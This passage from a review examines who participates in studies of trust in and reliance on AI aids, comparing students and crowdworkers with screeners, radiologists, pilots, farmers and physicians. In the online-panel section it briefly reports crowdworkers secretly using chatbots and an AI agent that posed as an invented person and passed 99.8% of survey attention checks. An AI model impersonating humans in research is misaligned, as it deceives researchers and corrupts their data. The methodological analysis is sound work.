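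A year later, Peters and Carman (2024) looked at where participants came from in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*. The 206 papers they reviewed came from the same database search, so the review covers largely the same literature and is not independent confirmation. Almost half of the papers (99) gave no country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81%) tested only people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries, nine tested only people from elsewhere, and 11 had mixed samples. Papers with broad conclusions were no more likely to have mixed samples than papers with limited ones.

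Van Berkel and colleagues could work out the participants' location for about 180 of their 283 studies, and in just over half of these everyone was in the US. Two studies had participants from South America and none had any from Africa. Half of the studies gave no information about participants' age, and three-quarters gave none about their education.

Peters and Carman have reason to think that culture affects how people respond to AI explanations. In psychological studies, Americans tended to explain behavior by a person's beliefs or character, while participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to social roles and circumstances. Educational software might give the first kind of explanation by telling a student that it "thinks" an exercise suits her level, or the second kind by telling her that the exercise suited most other students at that level. Of the 206 papers,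 183 tested explanations that refer to the system's internal workings, and none compared people's reactions to the two kinds. Peters and Carman therefore admit that it is still an open question whether culture affects these reactions.

How much national skew matters also depends on who the users are. An all-American sample is no drawback in a study for the U.S. Air Force, though its crews differ from students in other ways. It is a serious drawback in a study of a translation app. Van Berkel and colleagues describe a study that included travellers from the US, migrant workers in India and immigrants in the US. The migrants had the greatest need for translation, and existing apps did not meet it.

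### Online panels

Online panels make it cheap to recruit hundreds of people, and researchers use them heavily. Of the 206 papers in the 2024 review by Peters and Carman, 60 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 19 through Prolific. Most comparisons of online and laboratory participants address only whether they are attentive, not whether they resemble the intended users.

*Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2020) is a careful comparison of laboratory and online participants. Twenty-four people in a Stockholm laboratory, 24 on Prolific and 24 on Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos in which a virtual character gestured while speaking, and chose which movements looked more human. Two versions of an AI model generated the gestures. The three groups did not differ significantly in their preferences, their consistency or the time they took per pair.

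The laboratory participants were no more attentive either. Some videos contained an instruction to report them as broken, and only three people, all in the laboratory, missed one. In a harder check, participants saw the same video twice and had to say that there was no difference. Of the 72 participants, 32 failed at least once, at similar rates in all three groups. The one clear difference was that laboratory participants wrote longer comments at the end, which matters to researchers who rely on comments to learn why people dislike an interface.

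Good pay may explain much of this, since the online participants received about $28 an hour. In an earlier study of the same kind of gestures, which paid $9 an hour, more than three-quarters of the Mechanical Turk workers dropped out or failed the attention checks. Those checks were also harder to recognise, so Jonell and colleagues cannot separate the effect of pay from the effect of the checks. Their own Mechanical Turk workers had also each completed at least 10,000 earlier tasks, with an approval rate of 98% or more. A study that pays less and admits anyone may get worse data.

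The task also needed no training, since anyone who has watched people talk can judge whether a gesture looks natural. The experiment therefore shows that one group of laypeople can replace another, but not that laypeople can replace professionals. Jonell and colleagues propose repeating it with people who analyse gestures for a living.

Panel members differ from the general public as well as from professionals. Van Berkel and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which Mechanical Turk workers were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans overall, and data from 2020 in which about 75% of the workers were in the US and 16% in India. In the gesture experiment, panel members reported less experience with technology than the laboratory group, with average ratings of 3.8 out of 5 for Mechanical Turk workers, 4.0 for the Prolific group and 4.3 for the laboratory group. These groups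 were small and rated themselves, and experience with technology is not the same as experience with AI. Most explainable-AI studies of lay users collected no data on either, so it is hard to tell how unusual their participants were.

Some platforms let researchers select people by occupation, so researchers can also recruit real users from a panel. Salminen and colleagues recommend this as a way around the shortage. But job titles on profiles are self-reported, and people have a reason to lie if a title gets them paid work. On Prolific, Jonell and colleagues asked participants again about their age, gender, education and employment at the start of the study, without revealing which answers they needed. They turned away anyone whose answers did not match their profile. The same method would work for occupation, ideally with a few questions that only a member of the profession could answer.

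Chatbots have made even that less certain. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is easy to give to a chatbot, so the rate is probably lower for tasks like choosing between two videos. But in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), about a third of the Prolific participants Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions.

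A program can also take the whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answers as an invented person would, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. The study doesn't show how often this happens, but passing an attention check is no longer good evidence that a person took the survey.

Hidden AI use is particularly damaging in experiments on AI assistance, because it contaminates the group that is supposed to work without help. The imaginary beginners in the earlier example get 70% of cases right alone and 80% with the aid. If a third of the unaided group secretly consults a chatbot that is as good as the aid, the group's score rises to about 73%, and the measured benefit falls from 10 points to 7. Researchers might then attribute the smaller benefit to the participants' skill instead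 of their hidden chatbot use. Supervised laboratory sessions largely prevent this, which gives small in-person samples an advantage they lacked when Jonell and colleagues ran their comparison.

### What laws and official guidance require

Official rules on test participants apply mainly to organisations that buy, sell or field a system. Academic researchers are free to test whom they like, although some journals set limits. Salminen and colleagues quote a warning from the *Journal of Advertising Research* that it would probably reject, without review, main studies based on students or Mechanical Turk workers. They want journals to require researchers to state whether a technology is for a particular group and whether the participants belonged to it.

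In US law, section 139 of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, published by govinfo, defines operational testing of military equipment as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". Read literally, this defines the test's purpose and doesn't specify who must operate the equipment, but it's hard to see how a test could serve that purpose with operators very different from those users. The word "typical" also counts against unusually good participants. An expert test pilot is also a substitute for typical users, because the expert may cope with a confusing display that would defeat an average crew.

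The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on AI in the US Department of the Air Force, describes operational testing as measuring whether a system can accomplish its mission when "representative personnel" use it in the planned environment. Developmental testing checks the system against the contract and its key performance requirements.

Problems with trust are expensive to fix if they are found as late as an operational test, when the design is largely settled. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a US Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, lists calibrated trust (another name for appropriate trust) and human-machine teaming among the areas to test during development, to avoid costly rework. A developer who tests calibrated trust on engineers or students may still face that rework later.

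The US had no dedicated standard for such tests when the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) proposed to develop one in August 2025. HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) calls it critical that AI meets its objectives in realistic conditions with "actual users", particularly in high-risk applications.

Medical devices have more detailed guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers validate a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If doctors, nurses and patients each use the device differently, that means at least 45 people. Participants should live in the US, normally not work for the manufacturer, and receive about the same training as real users. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to satisfy the agency in some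 other way.

Fifteen people per group is far fewer than the 63 needed to detect a medium difference between two designs, because the test is meant to reveal problems. If a problem affects one nurse in five, the chance that at least one of 15 nurses encounters it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. The chance falls to 79% for a problem that affects one in ten, and to 14% for one in a hundred. A test of this size therefore gives little information about how often a rare but dangerous error will occur in service. Doctors can't count toward the 15 nurses, because testing doctors won't reveal a problem that only nurses have.

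Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into certain medical devices, to identify and reduce the risks of their use. Providers must consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and expected training of the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system professionally. They must also test the system, but the article does not set a minimum number of participants or require them to be intended users. A provider could in principle comply by reasoning about what a hospital's staff will know, without testing the system with any of them.

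One advantage of this wording over a rule about typical or representative users is that a provider has to consider the future workforce as well as the present one, because expected training can include training that nobody has received yet. The duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 9 would not help a European drone crew.

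## Trust and reliance when different groups do the same task

The most direct way to test whether substitute participants give misleading results is to have them and the intended users do the same task with the same aid. These experiments are usually small because professionals are hard to recruit.

### Airport screeners and students

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified airport screeners, who had worked in the job for 16 months on average, and 31 students who had never done it. The researchers dropped one student for very poor performance.

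Participants looked at 265 X-ray images of cabin bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. They had 20 seconds to pass each bag or mark the weapon. A random half of each group could use a diagnostic aid. They could leave it off, have it warn them that a bag contained a weapon, or have it draw a red frame around the suspected weapon. The aid was right 75% of the time. It raised an alarm for every bag with a weapon, but it sometimes framed the wrong object or raised an alarm for a harmless bag. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

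| | Students, no aid | Students, with aid | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (*d*′) | 1.15 | 1.49 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Weapons located correctly | 42% | 57% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | – | 3.95 | – | 4.27 |
| Alarms followed | – | 58% | – | 76% |
| All-clears accepted | – | 88% | – | 96% |

The first row measures how well people told dangerous bags from harmless ones:

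*d*′ = *z*(share of weapons detected) − *z*(share of harmless bags stopped),

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations. Someone who guesses scores 0.

The aid clearly helped the students but did little for the screeners, who performed better without it than the students did with it. The evidence that the benefit differed between the groups is stronger for locating weapons (p = 0.009) than for detecting them (p = 0.060). With 15 people in each condition, the screeners' true gain in *d*′ could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.25.

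An airport that bought the aid because of a study of students would therefore have expected a large improvement and probably seen a small one. It would also have expected its staff to dismiss about four in ten alarms, but the screeners who used the aid dismissed only about one in four. A designer who had seen only the students' results might have made the alarms harder to ignore, which could do harm if screeners already follow them often enough.

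This did not show up in the trust ratings. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.079, but its averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 0.4.) The groups may still have trusted the aid differently, because with 15 people in each, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or larger.

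Three of the 15 professional screeners with access to the aid never turned it on, whereas no student rejected it completely. Chavaillaz and colleagues left these three out when they calculated how often screeners followed alarms and accepted all-clears, so the professionals were more divided than the averages suggest.

Chavaillaz and colleagues also had to make the task easy enough for students. They used only guns and knives, whose shapes most people know, and showed the images in grey because students don't know what the colours in a real X-ray image mean. The screeners might have gained more from the aid with explosives, which are harder to recognise. Any experiment that gives two groups the same task has this problem, because the less skilled group has to be able to do it.

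### Agreeing with an aid and relying on it

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners followed the aid more because they were better at judging how reliable it was. A simpler explanation is that the screeners and the aid were both usually right and so usually agreed. The study counted an alarm as followed whenever the participant reported a weapon, even if they would have found it without help.

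The people who worked without the aid make it possible to estimate how much agreement skill alone would produce. Suppose that false alarms and wrongly placed frames were equally common. Then 80% of the alarms were for bags that did contain a weapon. Converting the published scores back into percentages, screeners without the aid detected about 76% of weapons and stopped about 6% of harmless bags. They would have agreed with

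0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 6% ≈ 62%

of the alarms without seeing any of them. Students without the aid detected about 48% of weapons and stopped about 11% of harmless bags, so they would have agreed with about 41%.

The gap between the groups is therefore about 21 percentage points without the aid and 18 points with it. Seeing the alarms raised agreement by about 14 points among screeners and 17 among students. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the aid influenced both groups to a similar degree and that most of the difference in following alarms came from skill. The pattern is the same for all-clears. Without the aid, screeners passed about 94% of harmless bags and students about 89%, close to the 96% and 88% of all-clears they accepted.

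A student-only study would still have been wrong about how often screeners act in line with the aid. But it might have been roughly right about how much the aid influences people, which is closer to what most researchers mean by reliance. To measure that influence, researchers need to know what each participant would have done without the aid.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Another way to separate reliance from skill is to give people wrong advice, since skilled people should seldom reach the same wrong answer on their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

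| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

A researcher who studied only inexperienced radiologists would have correctly concluded that wrong advice misleads radiologists, but would have overestimated how much it misleads the most experienced ones. Studying only moderately experienced radiologists would have been little better, at least on this measure. However, the inexperienced group was significantly more likely than either of the others to follow a suggested grade that was too high.

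In a clinic, the accuracy gap between inexperienced and very experienced radiologists depends on how often the AI is wrong. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of all cases right and the very experienced about 71%. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong and the radiologists behaved as before, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. But the radiologists might check the AI's suggestions less if it were seldom wrong.

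Dratsch and colleagues compared cases that had right suggestions with cases that had wrong ones, so some of the drop could have come from differences between the cases. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports a better-controlled comparison, in which nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there. The least experienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only seven times with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 out of 30 for the most experienced.

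The three groups were almost equally accurate on these scans without AI, so worse scan reading doesn't explain why the least experienced readers were more easily misled. Experience seems to have changed how much weight readers gave the AI. But each group's 30 ratings came from only three people, so one unusually stubborn or compliant reader could have changed the result.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. The way researchers count automation bias can also be a problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast images with risk estimates from a language model. The study counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so a trainee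 who would have made the same mistake alone counts as biased. Beginners make more mistakes than experts without AI, so this rule would exaggerate the difference between the two groups unless the researchers also recorded errors made without AI.

Professionals can also gain little from an aid that is much better at the task than they are. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. We can't tell from these scores whether the physicians rejected correct answers or never obtained them.

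### Pilots, farmers and forecasters

Researchers who test students cannot assume that professionals would rely on the system less, because in at least one experiment the professionals relied on it more. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) describes how Riley compared pilots with college undergraduates in the 1990s. The task was to tell letters from numbers with the help of automation that sometimes failed. The pilots were more likely than the students to rely on the faulty automation, and participants did not use it less after each failure. Riley's explanation was that errors in the experiment had much less serious consequences than errors in a cockpit.

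Sanchez found the opposite with farmers. Participants in his simulator steered an agricultural vehicle for an hour while an automated system watched for obstacles. They could check the system by holding down a key to see outside, but they couldn't steer while holding it. Nearly all of the system's errors were false alarms for half of the participants and missed obstacles for the other half. Sanchez compared 20 people who had experience with agricultural vehicles to younger adults who had none.

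The farmers checked alarms significantly more often than the non-farmers. The difference was clearest when the system's usual error was to miss obstacles. Its alarms were almost always right in that case, and during the second half hour most non-farmers began to act on them without looking, while at least 70% of the farmers kept checking. The farmers weren't especially suspicious when the system was silent, however. Over the first half hour, both groups of farmers became more willing to accept the silence, a change Sanchez did not see in the non-farmers.

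Sanchez suggests that farmers bring habits from using their own machines. Checking an alarm makes sense because collisions are expensive, especially during harvest. Farm equipment also gives false alarms more often than it misses something, so farmers have learned that they are usually safe when no alarm sounds. He doubts that sorting letters from numbers would have brought out pilots' habits in the same way.

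The type of error the system made had a larger effect on reliance on alarms (η² = 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1) than farming experience did (η² = 0.25). Farmers and non-farmers both checked alarms more when the system tended to raise false ones. If it tended to miss obstacles, both groups checked for them more when no alarm sounded. A study of only non-farmers would have correctly shown that people adapt to the kind of error a system makes, but it would have given a wrong estimate of how often farmers check its alarms.

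*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that national security professionals discounted algorithmic advice more than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experienced radiologists, by contrast, benefited from resisting wrong suggestions. Assuming that experts rely less on advice is therefore a poor way to correct the results of a student sample, and even where experts do rely less, the effect may be good or bad.

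### Trust ratings and behaviour

The farmers checked the automation's alarms more than the non-farmers did, but gave it about the same trust ratings and made similar estimates of its reliability. One likely reason is that a questionnaire covers the system as a whole. If farmers are more suspicious of alarms but at least as willing to accept silence, one overall rating can hide both tendencies.

In the baggage study, students who gave the aid higher trust ratings followed its alarms more often (a correlation of 0.56). Among screeners, trust ratings and following alarms were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). A designer who had seen only the student data might conclude that raising operators' trust would make them follow alarms more often. With 15 students and 12 screeners, however, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

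The US Army has looked for the same link among its own pilots. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once. They could hand any task to the automation on their own initiative or when prompted. They rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each one.

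Aviators who generally trusted automation also rated this system higher, but neither rating predicted how much they used it. The type of task was a better predictor. Across 68 trials, aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

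A study of 17 people can reliably detect a correlation between general trust and use only if it is about 0.6 or more, so a weaker one could exist. The trials were also short, which is perhaps why the aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. They may have had too little time to notice the difference. Even so, the Army would have learned little about how these aviators used the automation by asking how much they trusted it.

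Average ratings can also hide differences in how people respond to failure. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* found no significant difference between the average trust ratings of younger and older adults, but younger adults lowered their ratings more when the car's automation failed. Researchers who tested only younger adults might therefore overestimate how much trust older drivers would lose in a failing car.

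Similar trust ratings from students and professionals are not good evidence that one group can replace the other in a study of reliance. Researchers have to record what people do, and where a system produces both alarms and all-clears, they should count responses to each separately.

### Trust ratings across countries

Researchers can study many more people when they ask for opinions instead of observing behaviour. In *Factors Influencing Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues analysed answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read 12 short scenarios in which an algorithm performed either a low-stakes task, such as recommending a restaurant, or a high-stakes one, such as helping a court decide a case. They rated how likely they were to trust the algorithm and recommend it, from 0 to 5.

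Differences between countries were small. After adjusting for age, gender, familiarity with algorithms and other traits, ratings were significantly lower than in Armenia, the comparison country, in only three of the other 19 countries. They were 0.24 points lower in Japan, 0.16 in the UK and 0.12 in the US. Each extra point of self-rated familiarity, also on a scale from 0 to 5, was associated with a rating 0.55 points higher, more than twice the gap between Japan and Armenia.

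The effect of statistical knowledge depended on the stakes. In scenarios that briefly described the algorithm's method, people who answered every question on a statistics test correctly rated high-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points lower than people who answered none correctly, and low-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points higher. If these ratings reflect behaviour, a sample of statistics students would make people in general seem more trusting of music recommendations and more suspicious of hiring software than they are, and researchers could not correct both errors with the same adjustment for knowledge.

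The samples make it hard to draw conclusions about whole countries. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues recruited through social media, and the national groups also differed in age, with a median of 19 in India and Indonesia but about 35 in Armenia and Spain. Only 13 participants came from Turkey. More than 1,300 other people took part without providing complete data. The strong link between familiarity and trust may also be exaggerated, because each person rated both, and some people choose high numbers for everything.

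Professionals can also be poor stand-ins for ordinary users. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) compared young adults, military participants and older adults on their trust in consumer technology. Automation used to be mainly for highly trained people, such as pilots and operators of industrial plants, so Pak and colleagues warn that earlier findings may not carry over to consumer products. For example, studies of pilots may be a poor guide to designing cars for the public.

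### Why the groups differ

Groups that differ in expertise usually differ in other ways as well, and any of these could explain the results.

Age is one possible explanation. The screeners were 46 on average and the students 26, and Sanchez's farmers were also significantly older than the non-farmers. Age could explain much of his result, because in another part of the same research, older adults without farming experience also checked alarms more than younger ones did. The farmers also scored lower on tests of processing speed, vocabulary and spatial reasoning. But age can't explain both studies in the same way, since the older group followed alarms less in the tractor simulator and more in the baggage task. In the 20-country study, people who were 20 years older reported trust only about 0.12 points lower.

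These experiments hardly test the popular explanation that stakes affect how much people rely on automation. Riley's pilots may have relied on faulty automation because mistakes in a laboratory have little consequence, while Sanchez's farmers may have distrusted alarms because they acted as if mistakes would have serious consequences. Both accounts are plausible, but if professionals can respond either to the laboratory's stakes or to those of their job, stakes can explain any result after the fact. A researcher could test the idea by randomly assigning some pilots to lose money for errors and others to lose nothing.

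Familiarity with the tool may also explain why groups differ. The most detailed setting in the baggage study, a red frame around the suspected weapon, resembled the equipment at most international airports. Screeners may have followed the alarms partly because they knew the format. Familiarity also had the strongest link with trust in the 20-country study. Yet among the Army aviators, those who often used automation in daily life used it no more in the experiment than the others did. Familiarity may affect what people say about machines more than how they use them, though there were few aviators and probably all of them knew automation well.

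How good the aid is compared with the person best explains who benefits. If we count only whether a bag contained a weapon and again assume that the two kinds of error were equally common, the baggage aid alone was right about 88% of the time, screeners without it about 85%, and students without it about 68%. The students therefore had much more to gain. With the aid, screeners reached about 88% and students about 76%. The students achieved less than half of their possible gain and would have done better to accept every alarm and all-clear.

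However, this comparison doesn't explain who relies on an aid. If people relied on machines in proportion to what they could gain, the students should have responded much more strongly to the alarms than the screeners did, but the estimates above suggest only a slightly stronger response. The readers of brain scans were about equally accurate on their own but differed in how easily the AI misled them. The professionals in Logg and colleagues' study lost accuracy because they discounted advice that would have helped.

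Researchers can't randomly assign people to be screeners or farmers, which leaves all these explanations possible. Chavaillaz and colleagues randomly assigned the aid within each group, so they can say how it affected these screeners and these students, but not which trait made the difference. An airport that plans to hire many 20-year-olds needs to know which trait it was, while one with a workforce like the study's doesn't, since its screeners will probably gain little either way. If training explains the difference, the new staff will come to respond like today's screeners after training, but if age explains it, they may respond more like the students.

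Researchers could separate some of these causes by recruiting older lay people and young professionals. They could also randomly assign one part of expertise, training. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved quickly up to about 50 hours of computer-based training and more slowly afterwards. Fifty hours is long for an experiment, but students could complete it in a term. If a random half did the training and then both halves used the aid, any difference in how much they gained from the aid would be due to the training.

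## Findings from students and the public tested again on professionals

Few experiments compare professionals and substitute participants on the same task. More often, one study reports an effect in students or internet volunteers and another looks for it in professionals. Several findings about automation have also appeared in professionals when tested this way, and they are the best evidence that researchers can learn something about the intended users by studying substitutes.

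### Automation bias in students and airline pilots

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 undergraduates on a simplified flying task. In eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and watched for gauges that went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

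The aid was designed not to announce six of the 100 events, and to give a recommendation at six others that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although they knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate and the aid was not. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

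Airline pilots make the same two kinds of error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed roughly half of the failures that came without a warning. When a false engine-fire warning came on, they tended to shut down the engine even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

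All of these pilots flew with automation, however, so their errors alone can't show that automation was the cause. Skitka calls the idea that automation makes people less vigilant a "working assumption" of the group's research. The student experiment could test this assumption because half the students worked without the aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, but the pilots faced different events, so the two error rates don't show which group is more prone to automation bias.

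Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Holding pilots accountable in the same way made no significant difference, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. With about a dozen pilots in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Accountability may well help pilots too, but an airline that adopted it because of the student result would be taking a chance.

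### Automation complacency in pilots and controllers

The students' failure to detect those events is also an example of automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that both occur in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

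In early experiments, students missed many of an automated engine monitor's failures when they supervised it while doing two other tasks, but few when supervising it was their only task. Later experiments found complacency in private pilots doing a similar task and in air traffic controllers. The controllers were worse at spotting a conflict between aircraft when their aid had missed it than when they had no aid.

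Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people make this error because, when they have several things to do, they turn their attention to the tasks the machine isn't doing. Pilots and controllers also have more to watch than they can watch at once. That is a better reason to expect the same error in professionals than the number of groups that have shown it so far.

The explanation also suggests that professionals would be less complacent than students when their other tasks leave them more attention to spare. In Skitka's experiment, keeping the symbol on the target with a joystick took the most steady attention. An experienced pilot might find this easy and have attention left for the gauges, but a professional whose other duties are harder than the students' joystick task might have less to spare and miss more.

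### Physicians and a wrong classification

The newest case began with a study of the public. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) asked 99 volunteers from Prolific to imagine that they were doctors. The volunteers saw 60 patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one an invented drug, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. A label described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The label was wrong, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

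The volunteers could have discovered this from their own results, but they still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. In a second experiment, with 170 psychology students, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The students made the same mistake about the labels and also believed the drug worked.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, repeated both experiments with physicians and told them that an AI had classified the patients. There was reason to expect better results, since earlier research had found that experts are often better than novices at ignoring irrelevant information. But the physicians made the same errors:

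| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians analysed | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians rated the useless drug almost as highly as the effective one. The wording of the question may partly explain this. The researchers calculated the correct rating by subtracting the recovery rate without the drug from the rate with it. But in both experiments 70% of treated patients recovered, and the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70. Many physicians may simply have reported how often treated patients got better. That would still be a serious mistake, but a different one from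 trusting the AI. Such a misreading also can't explain why they gave lower ratings for the "lowly sensitive" patients, who recovered just as often.

Following the label also made it harder for physicians to find out that the label was wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. Physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients rated the drug as more effective for them (a correlation of 0.40). Vinas and colleagues point out that this correlation does not prove the extra doses changed the ratings.

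The physicians' opinions of AI did not explain who followed the label. In the first experiment, neither their general attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients.

### How much the physicians add

The disease and the drug were imaginary, so the physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge. Vinas and colleagues chose this design to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, but such knowledge is much of what distinguishes a physician from an internet volunteer. A cardiologist who sees an AI label a patient as unlikely to respond to a familiar heart drug can check the label against the patient's history and her own experience with similar patients. The experiments found no sign that medical training makes people better at learning from a series of outcomes, but they didn't test whether physicians would catch an AI's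 mistake about a disease they know.

Vinas and colleagues also concede that it may have been reasonable to defer to the AI. Physicians learn to work within established protocols, and nobody told these physicians whether the AI was experimental or already validated. How reasonable it was depends on how sure they were of the label at the start. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 17 "lowly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 12 of them recover. Suppose that the physician took the label to mean that only 40% of such patients would recover with the drug. (The 40% is an assumption.) Twelve recoveries out of 17 are then

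(0.7/0.4)¹² × (0.3/0.6)⁵ ≈ 26

times as likely if the label is wrong as if it is right. A physician who was 95% sure of the label at first should have ended up only about 42% sure, but one who began 99% sure could still have been 79% sure. Continuing to rely on the label therefore made sense only for someone who was almost certain of it at the start, or who had treated few of these patients.

The participants may not all have been physicians. They came from Prolific, which selected them by the profession on their profiles, and Vinas and colleagues then asked whether they worked in healthcare and as a doctor. Nobody answered no to either question, but this is weak confirmation, because anyone who had lied on their profile to get into such studies would know which answer to give. In the gesture experiment described earlier, Jonell and colleagues avoided this problem by not revealing which answers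 they needed.

Impostors are unlikely to explain the whole result, though. In the first experiment, participants treated "highly sensitive" patients 34 percentage points more often than "lowly sensitive" ones. If the real physicians had ignored the label, about a third of the sample would have had to be impostors who treated every "highly sensitive" patient and nobody else, or a larger share if the impostors were less extreme. A smaller number could still easily have made physicians look more like the public than they are. Physicians who take online surveys for pay may also differ from their colleagues, and none of them were treating real patients in the study.

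The two studies differed in too many ways to compare the physicians directly with the public. In 2025, the researchers also told the volunteers that their budget for the drug was either scarce or abundant. When the drug worked, volunteers with an abundant budget treated both kinds of patient at about the same rate, and gave the "highly sensitive" patients a better rating only at the end. The physicians had no budget and still treated the two kinds of patient very differently. They seem to have made the larger error, but the label came from an AI only in their version of the study. Being a physician, the mention of AI and the missing budget could each have made the difference.

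### Repeating a direction and repeating a size

If professionals make the same error as students, nobody can dismiss it as an amateur's mistake. This is enough to refute the claim that training protects people, or to show that a risk deserves attention before a system goes into service. Many decisions also depend on how large the error is, and for these, knowing only that professionals make it too may not help much.

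In the physicians' first experiment, the wrong label led the average participant to treat about ten fewer of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients. Each patient who went without the drug was 50 percentage points less likely to recover, so the label led to about five fewer recoveries. A hospital deciding how much to spend on checking an AI's classifications needs to know whether the loss is closer to five recoveries or to one, and it can't learn that from a study of volunteers that shows only the direction of the effect.

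Even if two groups make the same errors with an aid, it may help one and harm the other. Skitka's students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.7 without it, mainly because it helped them at the 88 events where it worked properly. They got 94% of those right with the aid and 82% without it. Hypothetical pilots might get 92% of those events right without the aid (an invented figure) but otherwise perform exactly like the students, falling for the aid's mistakes just as often. They would score 88.7 with the aid and 92.8 without it.

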